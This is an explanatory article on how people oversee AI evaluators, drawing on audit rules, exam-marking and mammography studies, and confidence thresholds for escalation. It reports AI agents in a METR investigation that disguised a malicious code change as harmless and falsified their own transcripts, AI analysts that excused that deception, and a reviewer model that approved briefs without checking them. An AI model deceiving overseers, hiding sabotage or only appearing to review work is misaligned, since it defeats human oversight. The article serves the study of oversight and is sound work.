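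Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that got through as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5% (27/600) of the briefs contained an error. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it mostly followed this arithmetic, checking every line at rates of 10% and above and usually checking nothing at 2%.

Lijo then used 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30% and varied what the reviewer knew about it.

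| What Lijo told the reviewer | Average lookups per brief | Briefs still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate is 30% (true) | About 9 | 0 of 40 |
| The error rate is 3% (false) | 1.85 | 9 of 40 |
| The error rate is 3%, but treat such claims as unverified | 2.05 | 7 of 40 |

The reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked at a line exposing the wrong figure. The 16 errors that escaped were all in reviews where it never looked at such a line. The warning to distrust the stated error rate hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. Based on the time values in the instructions, the false 3% figure saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an expected loss of 135 minutes later.

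For this kind of task, a supervisor could catch careless reviews by logging which evidence the reviewer opened and rejecting any approval without the required lookups. This check would be less useful in a safety investigation. A wrong revenue figure is obvious to anyone who sees the right one, but a reviewer could read a transcript of sabotage and still take it for an honest mistake. The experiment also used only one reviewer model, with costs written into its instructions and errors that Lijo planted. Human reviewers also rely too much on AI output, but perhaps for other reasons.

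Review can also be a waste. In a separate comparison, the same reviewer checked every line of 20 briefs by a smaller Claude model and found nothing to correct. Using the small model and reviewer together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the reviewer's model write the briefs alone, and neither arrangement let an error through.

### The duties of financial auditors

The engagement partner who leads a financial audit has long been responsible for its conclusion, even though other team members help examine the company's accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of public companies. Its *AS 1201* requires the partner, or team members who help with supervision, to check that the team performed and documented the work, met its objectives, and obtained results that support the conclusions. They must finish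 this review before the firm releases its audit report.

The partner can share the review work but keeps primary responsibility. She must personally review enough of the documentation, including the records of significant findings, to judge whether the conclusions are sound. The amount of supervision has to match the risk of a material misstatement, meaning an error in the accounts large enough to matter to the people who use them. It also depends on the company's size and complexity, the task, and the skill of the person doing it.

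*AS 1201* governs the supervision of people, so it applies to AI evaluators only by analogy. Its deadline for review is easy to apply to them, as is the rule that more risk requires more supervision. The partner's duty to read significant findings is harder to apply, because she depends partly on her team to bring important problems to her, and every member has a duty to raise concerns. In Anthropic's audit, the agent failed at this step. A reviewer who read only the findings that the agent's overall reports presented as significant would have missed two of the three saboteurs.

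The standard's appendix on specialists is a closer match, because a partner may lack the expertise to redo a specialist's work. She has to check whether the specialist did the agreed work and whether the findings fit the other evidence. If they don't fit, or if the specialist's report contains restrictions that affect its use, somebody ordinarily has to do more work. Similarly, a supervisor who can't reread every transcript can still check whether an AI evaluator's report fits its own transcript scores, which it did not in the case of two of Anthropic's saboteurs.

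In March 2026, Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) announced guidance on generative and agentic AI. The announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The FRC (2026) identifies three risks to audit quality: the output may be deficient, people may misuse it, or the audit method may not comply with the standards. Misuse is easy to overlook. For example, an evaluator could correctly report finding no sabotage in 50 transcripts, and a company could then wrongly present this as proof that the model is safe.

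Under the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), a human in the loop directs, authorises or reviews what the system does while it runs. For an AI agent, the person may set the goal and then review its work at specific control points, rather than approving every action. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists four ways to gain confidence in the output: system design, staff education, certification and human review. It leaves the extent of each to professional judgement, so it doesn't specify how much review a certified tool still needs. People remain accountable for the audit in any case, as Hinks (2026) reports in *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI*.

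American auditors do not yet have comparable guidance. In November 2025, PCAOB member Christina Ho called for clear principles on validating and documenting AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). An article for CalCPA, the California accountants' society, explains that the PCAOB's recent amendments cover technology-assisted analysis but not AI specifically.

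Inspectors can still find fault under the general rules. Some firms used AI to spot unusual accounting entries without documenting how they had calibrated the tool, what data it used or how they evaluated its false alarms. Missing documentation counts as a deficiency even if the AI was right. In audits of private companies, according to CalCPA, an AI-generated list of exceptions isn't sufficient evidence by itself, and the records must let an experienced outsider understand what the AI did and how the auditors judged its output. A similar record for AI evaluators would let somebody else check the review later. However, one PCAOB member has warned that excessive demands for documentation could make AI-assisted work more expensive to defend than manual sampling.

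### Appeals after the decision

Some organisations act on an AI evaluator's output first and review it only if somebody objects. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel that graded students this way. An AI examiner asked 247 students about their own code in 546 typed conversations, each with three questions and a standard limit of 16 minutes. One AI agent graded the conversation and another graded the code, and the course recorded the combined grade without prior human review. Students could appeal within a week, in which case teaching assistants would read the transcript and the code.

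Over three exercises, 21 students filed 23 appeals. The teaching assistants upheld 16, two of them only in part. They upheld all five appeals that contested the score for the conversation. Appeals were rare, since the course graded 461 combinations of student and exercise, but that doesn't mean mistakes were rare.

In the third exercise, the AI that graded the code deducted points for a fault in a file that the course staff had supplied. It did this in 148 of 216 reviews, but the mistake led to only 13 appeals, so at most 9% of the affected students complained. The stakes may have been too low for most to appeal, since the course later added seven points to each affected code score, which made up only a quarter of the grade. The appeals led the staff to correct the grades of students who had not appealed as well. If the mistakes had been unrelated, most would probably have gone uncorrected.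 Running the AI again would probably have repeated the mistake, because Sarne and colleagues regraded the code from 49 sittings five times each and got almost identical scores.

The course handled suspected misconduct differently. If the system flagged code as possibly not the student's own, it sent its assessment to staff and did not change the grade. Staff looked at these cases, and none affected a grade. This difference makes sense because a teaching assistant can raise a grade after an appeal, but a false accusation could harm a student even if the university later withdraws it.

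Appeals can protect a student because she receives the grade, remembers her answers and has a reason to object if the grade is too low. She can also ask for the transcript, and the course can correct its record. A student whose grade is too high has no reason to appeal, so appeals mostly correct grades that are too low.

A missed safety problem, like a grade that is too high, is unlikely to draw a complaint. The developer receives the verdict it hoped for and has little reason to contest it. The people the model might harm probably don't know that an evaluation took place, let alone which transcript the evaluator wrongly cleared. They have grounds to complain only after the harm has happened, and even then they may never learn that an evaluator could have prevented it.

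A team whose model wrongly fails a safety test will notice and argue, so a company that learns about its evaluator's mistakes only through complaints will hear mostly about false alarms. It might respond by making the evaluator more lenient, which would cause the evaluator to miss more real problems. To find the problems it misses, the company has to assign somebody to examine cleared cases even when nobody has complained, and to do so before any release that it couldn't reverse.

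## Why human review misses errors

A person assigned to check an AI evaluator's work can still miss its mistakes. She may have far more material than she can read, or she may read the relevant transcript and accept the evaluator's wrong account of it. Extra staff would help with unread material but would do little about reviewers who tend to agree with the first verdict they see.

### More material than anyone can read

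METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how far the material can exceed what people can check. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts had averaged only that length, reading them all would have taken one person more than 30 working years.

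AI analysts built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using free computing credits from OpenAI. For each of twelve types of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, the model read every transcript and listed the most relevant entries, explaining each and rating its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, searched some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators therefore mostly saw a model's summary of entries that the same model had selected and explained.

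According to METR, the AI analysts' reports were long, often hard to understand, and often didn't highlight the most important findings. Checking a claim was also slow, because a single message or line of reasoning meant little without its context. The team didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps, those covering large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks. METR concludes that its team had to defer substantially to the AI analysts.

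### What the AI analysts got wrong

Some of the recorded errors were factual. While preparing an early draft of a figure, an AI analyst missed a large amount of data, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented several differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, told to look for anything interesting, made many claims that didn't hold up, although it also found some real conflicts between agents.

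An early sweep for deception also missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which was a serious omission. The team discovered examples during follow-up work and added a sweep for this behaviour, which found at least 96 cases. Tracing the claims in the original analysis to their evidence could not have revealed the omission.

Errors of judgment were harder to recognise. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was investigating. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst's account was substantially misleading because it didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

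The team then had another AI analyst review the same behaviour. This analyst suggested that the original account might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, for all the agent knew, the code's owner might have too. But the other agents had no authority to approve anything. The second analysis therefore took the team further from the right answer, and anyone who treated the two analyses as independent would have become more confident in a mistake. METR saw no specific evidence that either analyst had deliberately understated the deception.

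METR treats its dependence on AI analysts as a limitation for three reasons. First, the analysts probably made other errors that nobody has caught. Second, their biases may have distorted the published anecdotes, making the agents look more innocent, more impressive or better coordinated than they were. The team couldn't verify some of these anecdotes by reading the transcripts closely. Third, the team couldn't rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled it.

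METR replies that the work was infeasible in six days without AI. That is a convincing reason to use AI analysts, but it doesn't make any particular finding more reliable, and METR doesn't claim it does. Better instructions improved the results somewhat, but METR still thinks a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

Some of the analysts' work was much easier to check. They estimated when each action in a transcript took place. OpenAI supplied the correct times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes. In about 139,000 further tests, the team hid a known time and compared it with the estimate. Half of these estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

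Random sampling also exposed a gap in the evidence. When the team had only about 285 transcripts, an AI analyst searched them for the agents that wrote 15 messages about the attack and found only three. OpenAI later provided a much larger set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages of all kinds, the analyst traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and probably found the author of six more.

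A person can check estimated times against a list of correct ones without reading a million tokens. No such list exists for whether agents acted deceptively, so readers of METR's report have more reason to trust its timeline than its accounts of what agents were thinking.

### Agreeing with a mark already on the page

Reading every transcript would not have corrected the charitable accounts if the reader had found them persuasive. Psychologists call this problem automation bias when people tend to accept a machine's answer and disregard evidence against it. They call it anchoring when a judgment people have already seen, from a person or a machine, pulls their own towards it.

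In *SoK*, a survey of how people and AI systems mark written law exams, Nagl (2026) warns that a grade can influence the next person who marks the same work. He cites *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (Vidal Rodeiro, 2007), which reports an experiment in which examiners re-marked 200 scripts from each of two British school exams, Classical Greek and English.

Two senior examiners in each subject each marked 100 scripts blind, with the original marks and comments removed, and another 100 with them visible. Together they marked all 200 scripts both ways. The table compares their marks with the original ones.

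| | Greek, blind | Greek, marks visible | English, blind | English, marks visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same mark | 17% | 50% | 3% | 36% |
| Average difference in marks | 1.97 | 0.67 | 5.64 | 1.84 |
| Differed by more than 10% of the available marks | 2.5% | 0% | 51.5% | 11.5% |

The Greek paper was worth 60 marks and the English paper 40. On the English paper, examiners who could not see the original mark disagreed with it substantially on about half the scripts. Seeing the mark removed most of that disagreement.

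Vidal Rodeiro points out that this could be a good thing. The senior examiners may have agreed because the original comments showed them something they would have missed. The experiment can't settle this, because nobody knew the correct mark for each script.

The average English marks suggest that anchoring played a part. When they marked blind, the senior examiners gave 3.2 marks more than the original examiners. With the original marks visible, the same two people gave only 0.65 more. Their own standard was evidently more generous, and they mostly abandoned it when they could see a stricter mark. Comments that drew attention to faults could also explain some of this change. Each subject had only two senior examiners, and they didn't have the full meeting that exam boards use to agree on a standard before live marking.

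Examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not the marks were visible, although some had expected the annotated scripts to go faster. A company that expects reviewers to work much faster because they can see the AI's verdict may therefore be counting on them to accept it.

If reviewers see an AI evaluator's verdicts before giving their own, they will agree with it more often, and the company will overestimate its accuracy. Vidal Rodeiro measured this effect in English exam marking, using an extended version of kappa. Agreement between the original and new marks was 0.44 when the senior examiners worked blind and 0.78 when they saw the original marks.

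Reviewers who see an earlier judgment may also repeat its omissions. Citing earlier research, Vidal Rodeiro notes that when one examiner misses something important, a colleague who sees the annotations may be more likely to miss it too. Similarly, a reviewer given an AI evaluator's report on ten suspicious passages could focus on those and overlook an eleventh. The overall reports in Anthropic's blind audit could have had this effect.

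### Wrong suggestions in medical images

The exam experiment concerned marks from other people. The clearest experiment on the effect of a machine's suggestions is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious the image looks. They believed a new AI product had suggested each rating, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

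Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating to 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These effects are large, even though the radiologists had the evidence in front of them. However, the study compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap combines the help from a right answer with the harm from a wrong one. It doesn't show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. The product was also simulated and was wrong in 30% of the later cases. The rate of mistaken agreement could differ for a real product with fewer or less obvious errors.

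The results still make it risky to assume that a reviewer will notice most errors she reads. In the coding example, the engineer recognised 80% of the wrong verdicts she read, so she could fix 72% of all mistakes by reading everything. If she recognised only 45.5%, like the very experienced radiologists, she could fix about 41%. Both figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured how often people who review AI evaluators recognise wrong verdicts.

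Another mammography experiment, the pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested whether explanations would help. Radiologists had a 78% chance of diagnosing correctly after a correct AI suggestion and a 72% chance of diagnosing incorrectly after an incorrect one. They often looked at heatmaps, which highlight parts of the image, frequently before looking at the suggestion. Yet neither varying the explanations nor trying to influence the radiologists' attitude to AI beforehand made a significant difference to error rates.

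Errors also did not differ significantly with experience in this study, whereas experience gave some protection in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. A pilot study could easily miss a modest benefit, so experience and explanations may still help. But a company can't assume that hiring a senior reviewer, or asking the evaluator to explain its verdicts, solves the problem.

An AI evaluator's explanation might even make reviewers more likely to miss its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident language from generative models could strengthen automation bias, but notes that the studies it identified hadn't tested this directly. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues saw only a suggested category, whereas a reviewer of sabotage verdicts might see a page of well-written argument.

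Reviewers can also mistakenly reject an AI's work. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns of algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm. A reviewer who has just caught an AI analyst inventing evidence may dismiss its next finding, even if it is correct. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong findings but reject more correct ones.

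### Giving a verdict before seeing the AI's

The most direct remedy for anchoring is a blind check, which Nagl recommends for examiners who use AI, although German law doesn't require it. In the exam experiment, hiding the earlier mark changed examiners' decisions, but the experiment doesn't show that the decisions improved.

In *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), Ofqual, England's exam regulator, compared four ways of reviewing a mark after a candidate queries it. The best results came from two clean re-marks, done without seeing the earlier marks, plus a procedure for resolving any difference. The existing review process came next, ahead of a single clean re-mark.

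One blind judgment was not enough to beat the ordinary review. A likely reason is that blinding removes the influence of an earlier mark but does not correct the examiner's own mistakes. The test may even have favoured clean marking, because the researchers estimated each script's true score by averaging independent clean marks.

A company also has to decide what to do when the human reviewer and the AI evaluator disagree. *Review of double marking research* (2014) explains that exam boards can combine two independent marks because examiners may legitimately differ and a script may have no single true score. Combining verdicts makes less sense when the evaluator is looking for sabotage. If the reviewer finds sabotage and the evaluator doesn't, averaging their verdicts is meaningless, and somebody should find out what one of them saw that the other missed.

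Comparing a human's grades with an AI's can correct errors in both. Nagl describes a study of American law exams in which researchers reviewed the largest differences between the professor's grades and the AI's, and found errors by each. If the professor had started from the AI's grades, many of these differences might never have appeared.

Blind checks take too long for a person to do them on 1,300 enormous transcripts. A faster version would hide only the AI analyst's interpretation. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator could have read the malicious change and its description before the analyst's account, and decided for herself whether the agent was being deceptive. This would help when the analyst's account is too charitable, but it wouldn't reveal omissions, because she would still have depended on the analyst to select the passage.

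### Making the reviewer open the evidence

A company can also require the reviewer to open the relevant evidence, which would probably have prevented the mistakes of Lijo's AI reviewer.

Nagl proposes something similar for AI grading. The AI would have to quote a passage for every point it awards, and a program would confirm that the passage is in the student's answer. That check can't establish whether the passage means what the AI claims or deserves the point. For instance, a student may state a rule only to reject it. When the student has left something out, there is no passage to quote, so the AI would have to give a reason instead.

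These limits matter for safety reviews. A reviewer who checked the evidence would catch an invented difference between two datasets, but could still accept the charitable account of the malicious change, because the analyst could quote the agent accurately while excusing its conduct.

The radiologists in the mammography results had the image in front of them and often still gave the wrong rating, so the reviewer has to open the evidence and also form her own view of it. The company could ask her to write one sentence on what the passage shows before showing her the AI's explanation. That would combine the look-up with a blind check, though nobody seems to have tested this combination on reviewers of AI evaluators.

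### Limiting the workload

Limiting the number of cases per reviewer directly addresses the shortage of time. AI evaluation has no established limit, so a company would have to measure how long a proper check takes. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each finding and had six hours a day for the work, they could check 36 findings a day. If an evaluator produced 100 findings a day, a single reviewer would leave 64 of them unchecked.

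The company could hire more reviewers for those 64, delay the decision, or act only on the findings that somebody has checked. It should at least label the others as unreviewed, because unread material otherwise tends to look approved. METR did something similar when it named the sweeps whose analysis its team had largely not had time to use, so readers can see where the investigation was thin.

Companies may prefer to reduce the workload by having the AI discard cases that look harmless, but this can change how people judge the rest. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that when AI screens out low-risk mammograms, radiologists may get lists with an unusually high share of cancers and unconsciously change how readily they call an image suspicious. A reviewer who sees only flagged transcripts could similarly change her idea of what counts as misconduct.

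More time helps reviewers who want to keep looking, but it wouldn't eliminate automation bias, because reviewers who believe they already have the answer don't use it. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed this bias with only 50 mammograms to rate, and the English examiners marked no faster when they could see the original marks.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

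A company can plant mistakes to test whether its reviewers catch them. Exam boards already test their markers in a similar way. *Quantifying marker agreement* (Bramley, 2007) describes on-screen systems that mix scripts with known correct marks into a marker's ordinary work. According to Nagl, hidden scripts like these can show when a marker is becoming harsher or more lenient.

To test someone who reviews an AI evaluator, the company would mix some deliberately wrong verdicts in with the real ones and count how many the reviewer corrects. If it planted 20 and she corrected 15, her catch rate would be 75%. If she also corrected 30 of the evaluator's own mistakes in the same batch, the evaluator probably made about 40 and she probably missed about 10. The company would have to remove every planted verdict before anyone relied on the results.

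This estimate assumes that the planted errors are about as easy to notice as the real ones. A reviewer who catches a wrong date may still miss the charitable account of the malicious change. A better planted error would be a verdict with an accurate description of that change and correct quotations from the agent, but the wrong conclusion that other agents' approval made the change acceptable. The batch should include both false accusations and misconduct that the evaluator has cleared, since a reviewer may be good at rejecting the first and poor at noticing the second. It should also include correct verdicts, to show whether the reviewer is rejecting good work.

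If a third of the verdicts in a test are planted errors, the reviewer will probably notice and become more careful than usual. In ordinary work, an evaluator might be right for weeks, which builds the kind of trust that Dratsch and colleagues created with ten correct suggestions. Spreading a few planted errors over several months would come closer to these conditions than an exam on a single afternoon, but measuring the catch rate would take longer.

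Nagl found no test of whether law examiners correct an AI's grade when it is confidently wrong, and thinks the method still has to pass one. Planting errors would provide that test, especially if the company also knew how the reviewer performs without AI. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) did both in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI results and then three times with simulated results, 12 of which were deliberately wrong (eight false alarms and four misses).

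A company could test its reviewers by having them read transcripts with and without the AI evaluator's verdict. If a reviewer recognises sabotage without the verdict but misses it when she sees a reassuring one, hiding the verdict should help. If she misses it both times, she needs more time, context or expertise, because she would still be wrong with the verdict hidden.

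## Choosing which judgments a person reviews

Careful review is slow, so a company may want its reviewers to skip the judgments that the evaluator probably got right. For example, the evaluator could attach a confidence score to each judgment, and the company could accept those with high scores and send the rest to reviewers. This is a limited form of deference, since nobody reads the accepted judgments one by one. The method works only if the evaluator's mistakes tend to get low scores.

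### Setting a threshold

In the coding case, the evaluator gives each transcript a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The engineer first judges a few hundred transcripts herself without seeing the verdicts. She then sorts them by the evaluator's confidence and finds a threshold at or above which the evaluator agrees with her often enough. From then on, the company accepts verdicts whose confidence reaches the threshold and sends her the others.

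Coverage is the share of cases that the company accepts without review. The error among accepted cases is the share of accepted cases that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, so fewer mistakes get through but people have more cases to review.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured this trade-off with AI judges that chose the better of two chatbot answers. A choice counted as right if it matched a human's preference. The table scales the results to 1,000 comparisons.

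| Target agreement with people | Accepted | Disagreements among accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4 judges everything) | 1,000 | 222 | 0 |
| 80% | 776 | 154 | 224 |
| 85% | 609 | 90 | 391 |

Raising the target from 80% to 85% avoided 64 disagreements but left 167 more cases for someone else to judge. The extra judging might not be worthwhile for ranking chatbots, but it might be for findings of cheating that could end a project.

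The simplest ways to get a confidence score are to read off the probability the model gives its own answer or to ask the model how sure it is. Jung and colleagues found that both made judges overconfident. They did better by showing the model examples of several people's past choices, having it imitate each person in turn, and averaging the results. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead ran the AI three times on each answer and flagged the answer for human review if exactly one run gave it full credit. This can catch an unstable judgment, but not a mistake the AI makes every time.

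The threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so a score of 0.9 doesn't have to mean the evaluator is right 90% of the time. An overconfident evaluator can still be useful if its wrong verdicts score lower than its right ones.

### The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*

When an engineer picks the threshold that looks best on her labelled cases, its low error rate may be due to luck. Suppose 200 of those cases are above a threshold and the evaluator got 10 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. Jung and colleagues use this upper estimate instead of the observed rate. They start with the strictest threshold and lower it step by step, stopping before the upper estimate exceeds the permitted error rate. The fixed order prevents them from trying many thresholds and keeping one that passed by chance.

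The resulting guarantee is

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here α is the permitted share of disagreements among accepted cases, and δ is the permitted chance that an unlucky set of labelled cases produces a threshold that is too low.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, with 500 labelled cases, a 90% agreement target and δ set at 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it met the target 90.8% of the time and accepted 55.7% of cases on average. When they used GPT-4 alone and set the threshold from the observed error, they accepted a similar share of cases (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits.

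The method starts with a cheap model and escalates to stronger ones when confidence is too low. If no model is confident enough, the method gives no verdict. People also agreed with each other less often about these undecided cases, which suggests that they were the more debatable ones.

Several papers from 2026 extend this approach. *SCOPE* also limits the error rate among accepted comparisons. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, an unsure judge returns both answers without choosing and can pass the pair to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* tries a second kind of AI evaluation on uncertain cases before abstaining, which lets it accept more of them.

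### What the average leaves out

All these guarantees are averages over cases like the ones people labelled. If the company accepts 1,000 verdicts at a 95% target, it can expect at most about 50 to be wrong, but it doesn't know which ones. A verdict may be much less reliable than the average if it belongs to a kind of case the evaluator handles badly.

The average error rate is especially misleading when problems are rare. If 1% of transcripts contain sabotage, an evaluator that confidently clears every transcript misses all the sabotage but has an error rate of only 1%, well within a 5% limit. A company that cares about missed sabotage therefore has to measure the miss rate separately.

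The guarantee also concerns agreement with people, who can be wrong. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns against reading such guarantees as "absolute correctness certificates".

Even an accurate average isn't enough in some settings, such as exams, where a student with a wrong grade doesn't benefit from other students' grades being right. German examination law requires examiners to read each script personally, according to Nagl, whose proposed AI grading system keeps that requirement.

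Another problem is that labelled cases are often related, because developers commonly run an agent many times on the same tasks, and attempts at a hard task tend to fail together. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* that 512 attempts at 32 web tasks carried about as much information as 39 unrelated attempts. A standard method that treated the attempts as unrelated accepted 98% of them, and was supposed to have a 5% chance of exceeding an error limit of 20%. When the researchers repeatedly drew new sets of attempts from the same tasks, the error exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the sets. They couldn't reproduce the failure in simulations, so it's unclear how common it is.

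They solve this by resampling whole tasks, keeping all the attempts at each one together, and accepting a threshold only if the error stays within the limit in nearly every sample. This is an approximation, not a mathematical guarantee, but it worked in their simulations and on separate test tasks. With a 10% limit, a small model trained for the job could decide 30% of the cases in a set of tool-use dialogues and 59% in a set of web tasks. In all of these cases, it rejected the attempt as a failure, so accepting an attempt as a success would still need some other check.

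Reliability on one kind of task also didn't carry over to another. The strongest general-purpose model could decide 70% of the web cases but none of the tool-use ones. No judge did well on one set of code repairs, because hidden tests determined whether a repair had worked and their results never appeared in the transcript.

### What escalation costs

The share of verdicts that need escalation varies widely between tasks. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. They escalated its uncertain verdicts to OpenAI's GPT-6, which costs 277 times as much per judgment. They escalated 25% of cases on a test of ordinary preferences and 65% on a test that required more reasoning. Across both tests, the combined system was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two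 new sets of cases, it had to escalate 74% to match GPT-6 and saved only about a quarter of the cost. A company therefore can't plan its staffing using the escalation rate from someone else's task.

Escalating to people costs more. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, had GPT-5 mark handwritten answers from 342 first-year exams and compared its marks with those of teaching assistants. They didn't ask the AI how confident it was. Instead, they fitted a statistical model to the AI's marks to estimate how likely each student was to earn each point, and then calculated

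risk = |AI's score − expected score|

If a strong student has a 90% chance of earning a point, a score of 1 has a risk of 0.1 and a score of 0 has a risk of 0.9. A person would grade the items whose risk was too high. The strictest filter also sent people every item that the AI gave almost no credit, because earlier studies had found that AI graders withheld deserved credit more often than they awarded undeserved credit.

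| Filter | Marks accepted | R² with assistants' marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.85 |
| Risk of 0.3 or less | 81% | 0.89 |
| Risk of 0.2 or less, and at least some credit | About 30% | 0.95 |

An R² of 1 would mean that the AI's marks predicted the assistants' marks perfectly. The claim that people had to mark about 70% of the items for the AI to reach human-level accuracy comes from the last row. "Human-level" is generous, because the study assumed every assistant's mark was correct. The 0.95 therefore measures agreement with the existing marks, and doesn't show whether two assistants would have agreed more or less closely.

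The 70% may also overstate the work involved. Many students skipped some or all of these questions, and the strictest filter sent people everything the AI had marked wrong, including blank pages that a person can check in seconds.

The filter can miss errors in a strong student's favor. If the AI gives her a point she didn't earn, the score matches expectations and passes both tests. A similar study, *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025), found that filtering by risk improved the quality of the marks only marginally.

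### Evaluators that rarely abstain

Instead of using a threshold, a company could let the evaluator abstain when it can't judge a case. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, compared how physicians and AI raters use that option. Ten physicians and nine AI models rated answers to 3,800 medical questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained. Each question had five answers, all written by AI models.

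The physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder. Their median abstention rate was 2.68% for the easiest group and 13.74% for the hardest. Seven of the nine AI raters abstained in at most 0.51% of their ratings, including the two that agreed most with the physicians, which never abstained. The other two abstained in 4.23% and 6.41% of their ratings and agreed with the physicians least.

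The best AI rater disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of answers and never abstained on any of them, so a supervisor who reviewed only its abstentions would have reviewed nothing. This doesn't prove that the AI raters should have abstained more. The instructions reserved abstention for a lack of medical expertise, not for any answer that the rater might get wrong, and physicians also differed greatly in how often they abstained. Abstaining at random would not make a rater safer, and Philipp and colleagues didn't test whether raters abstained on the answers they were likely to get wrong.

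### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best test of using AI scores to allocate human attention comes from medicine. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored mammograms from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

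The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports no significant rise in false positives.

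Finding more cancers doesn't show how many the radiologists missed, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, but it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. With AI, screening detected 80.5% of all the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

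These results support using AI scores to decide where a second reader is most useful. They don't support leaving cases unread, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial also can't separate the effect of allocating readers from the effect of the AI's help in finding cancers.

Interval cancers are an imperfect record of mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms for 119 interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer on only 31.1% of them. Some of the other cancers may have grown quickly after the screening. But random assignment should make such cancers about equally common in both groups, so the comparison is still informative.

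Most AI oversight has no comparable way to find missed cases. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms, and a doctor then diagnoses it without relying on the original verdict. Sabotage that an evaluator missed might never cause visible harm, or might cause harm that nobody traces back to the model. A company could keep cleared transcripts and check them against later incidents, but this would reveal only the sabotage that somebody eventually noticed.

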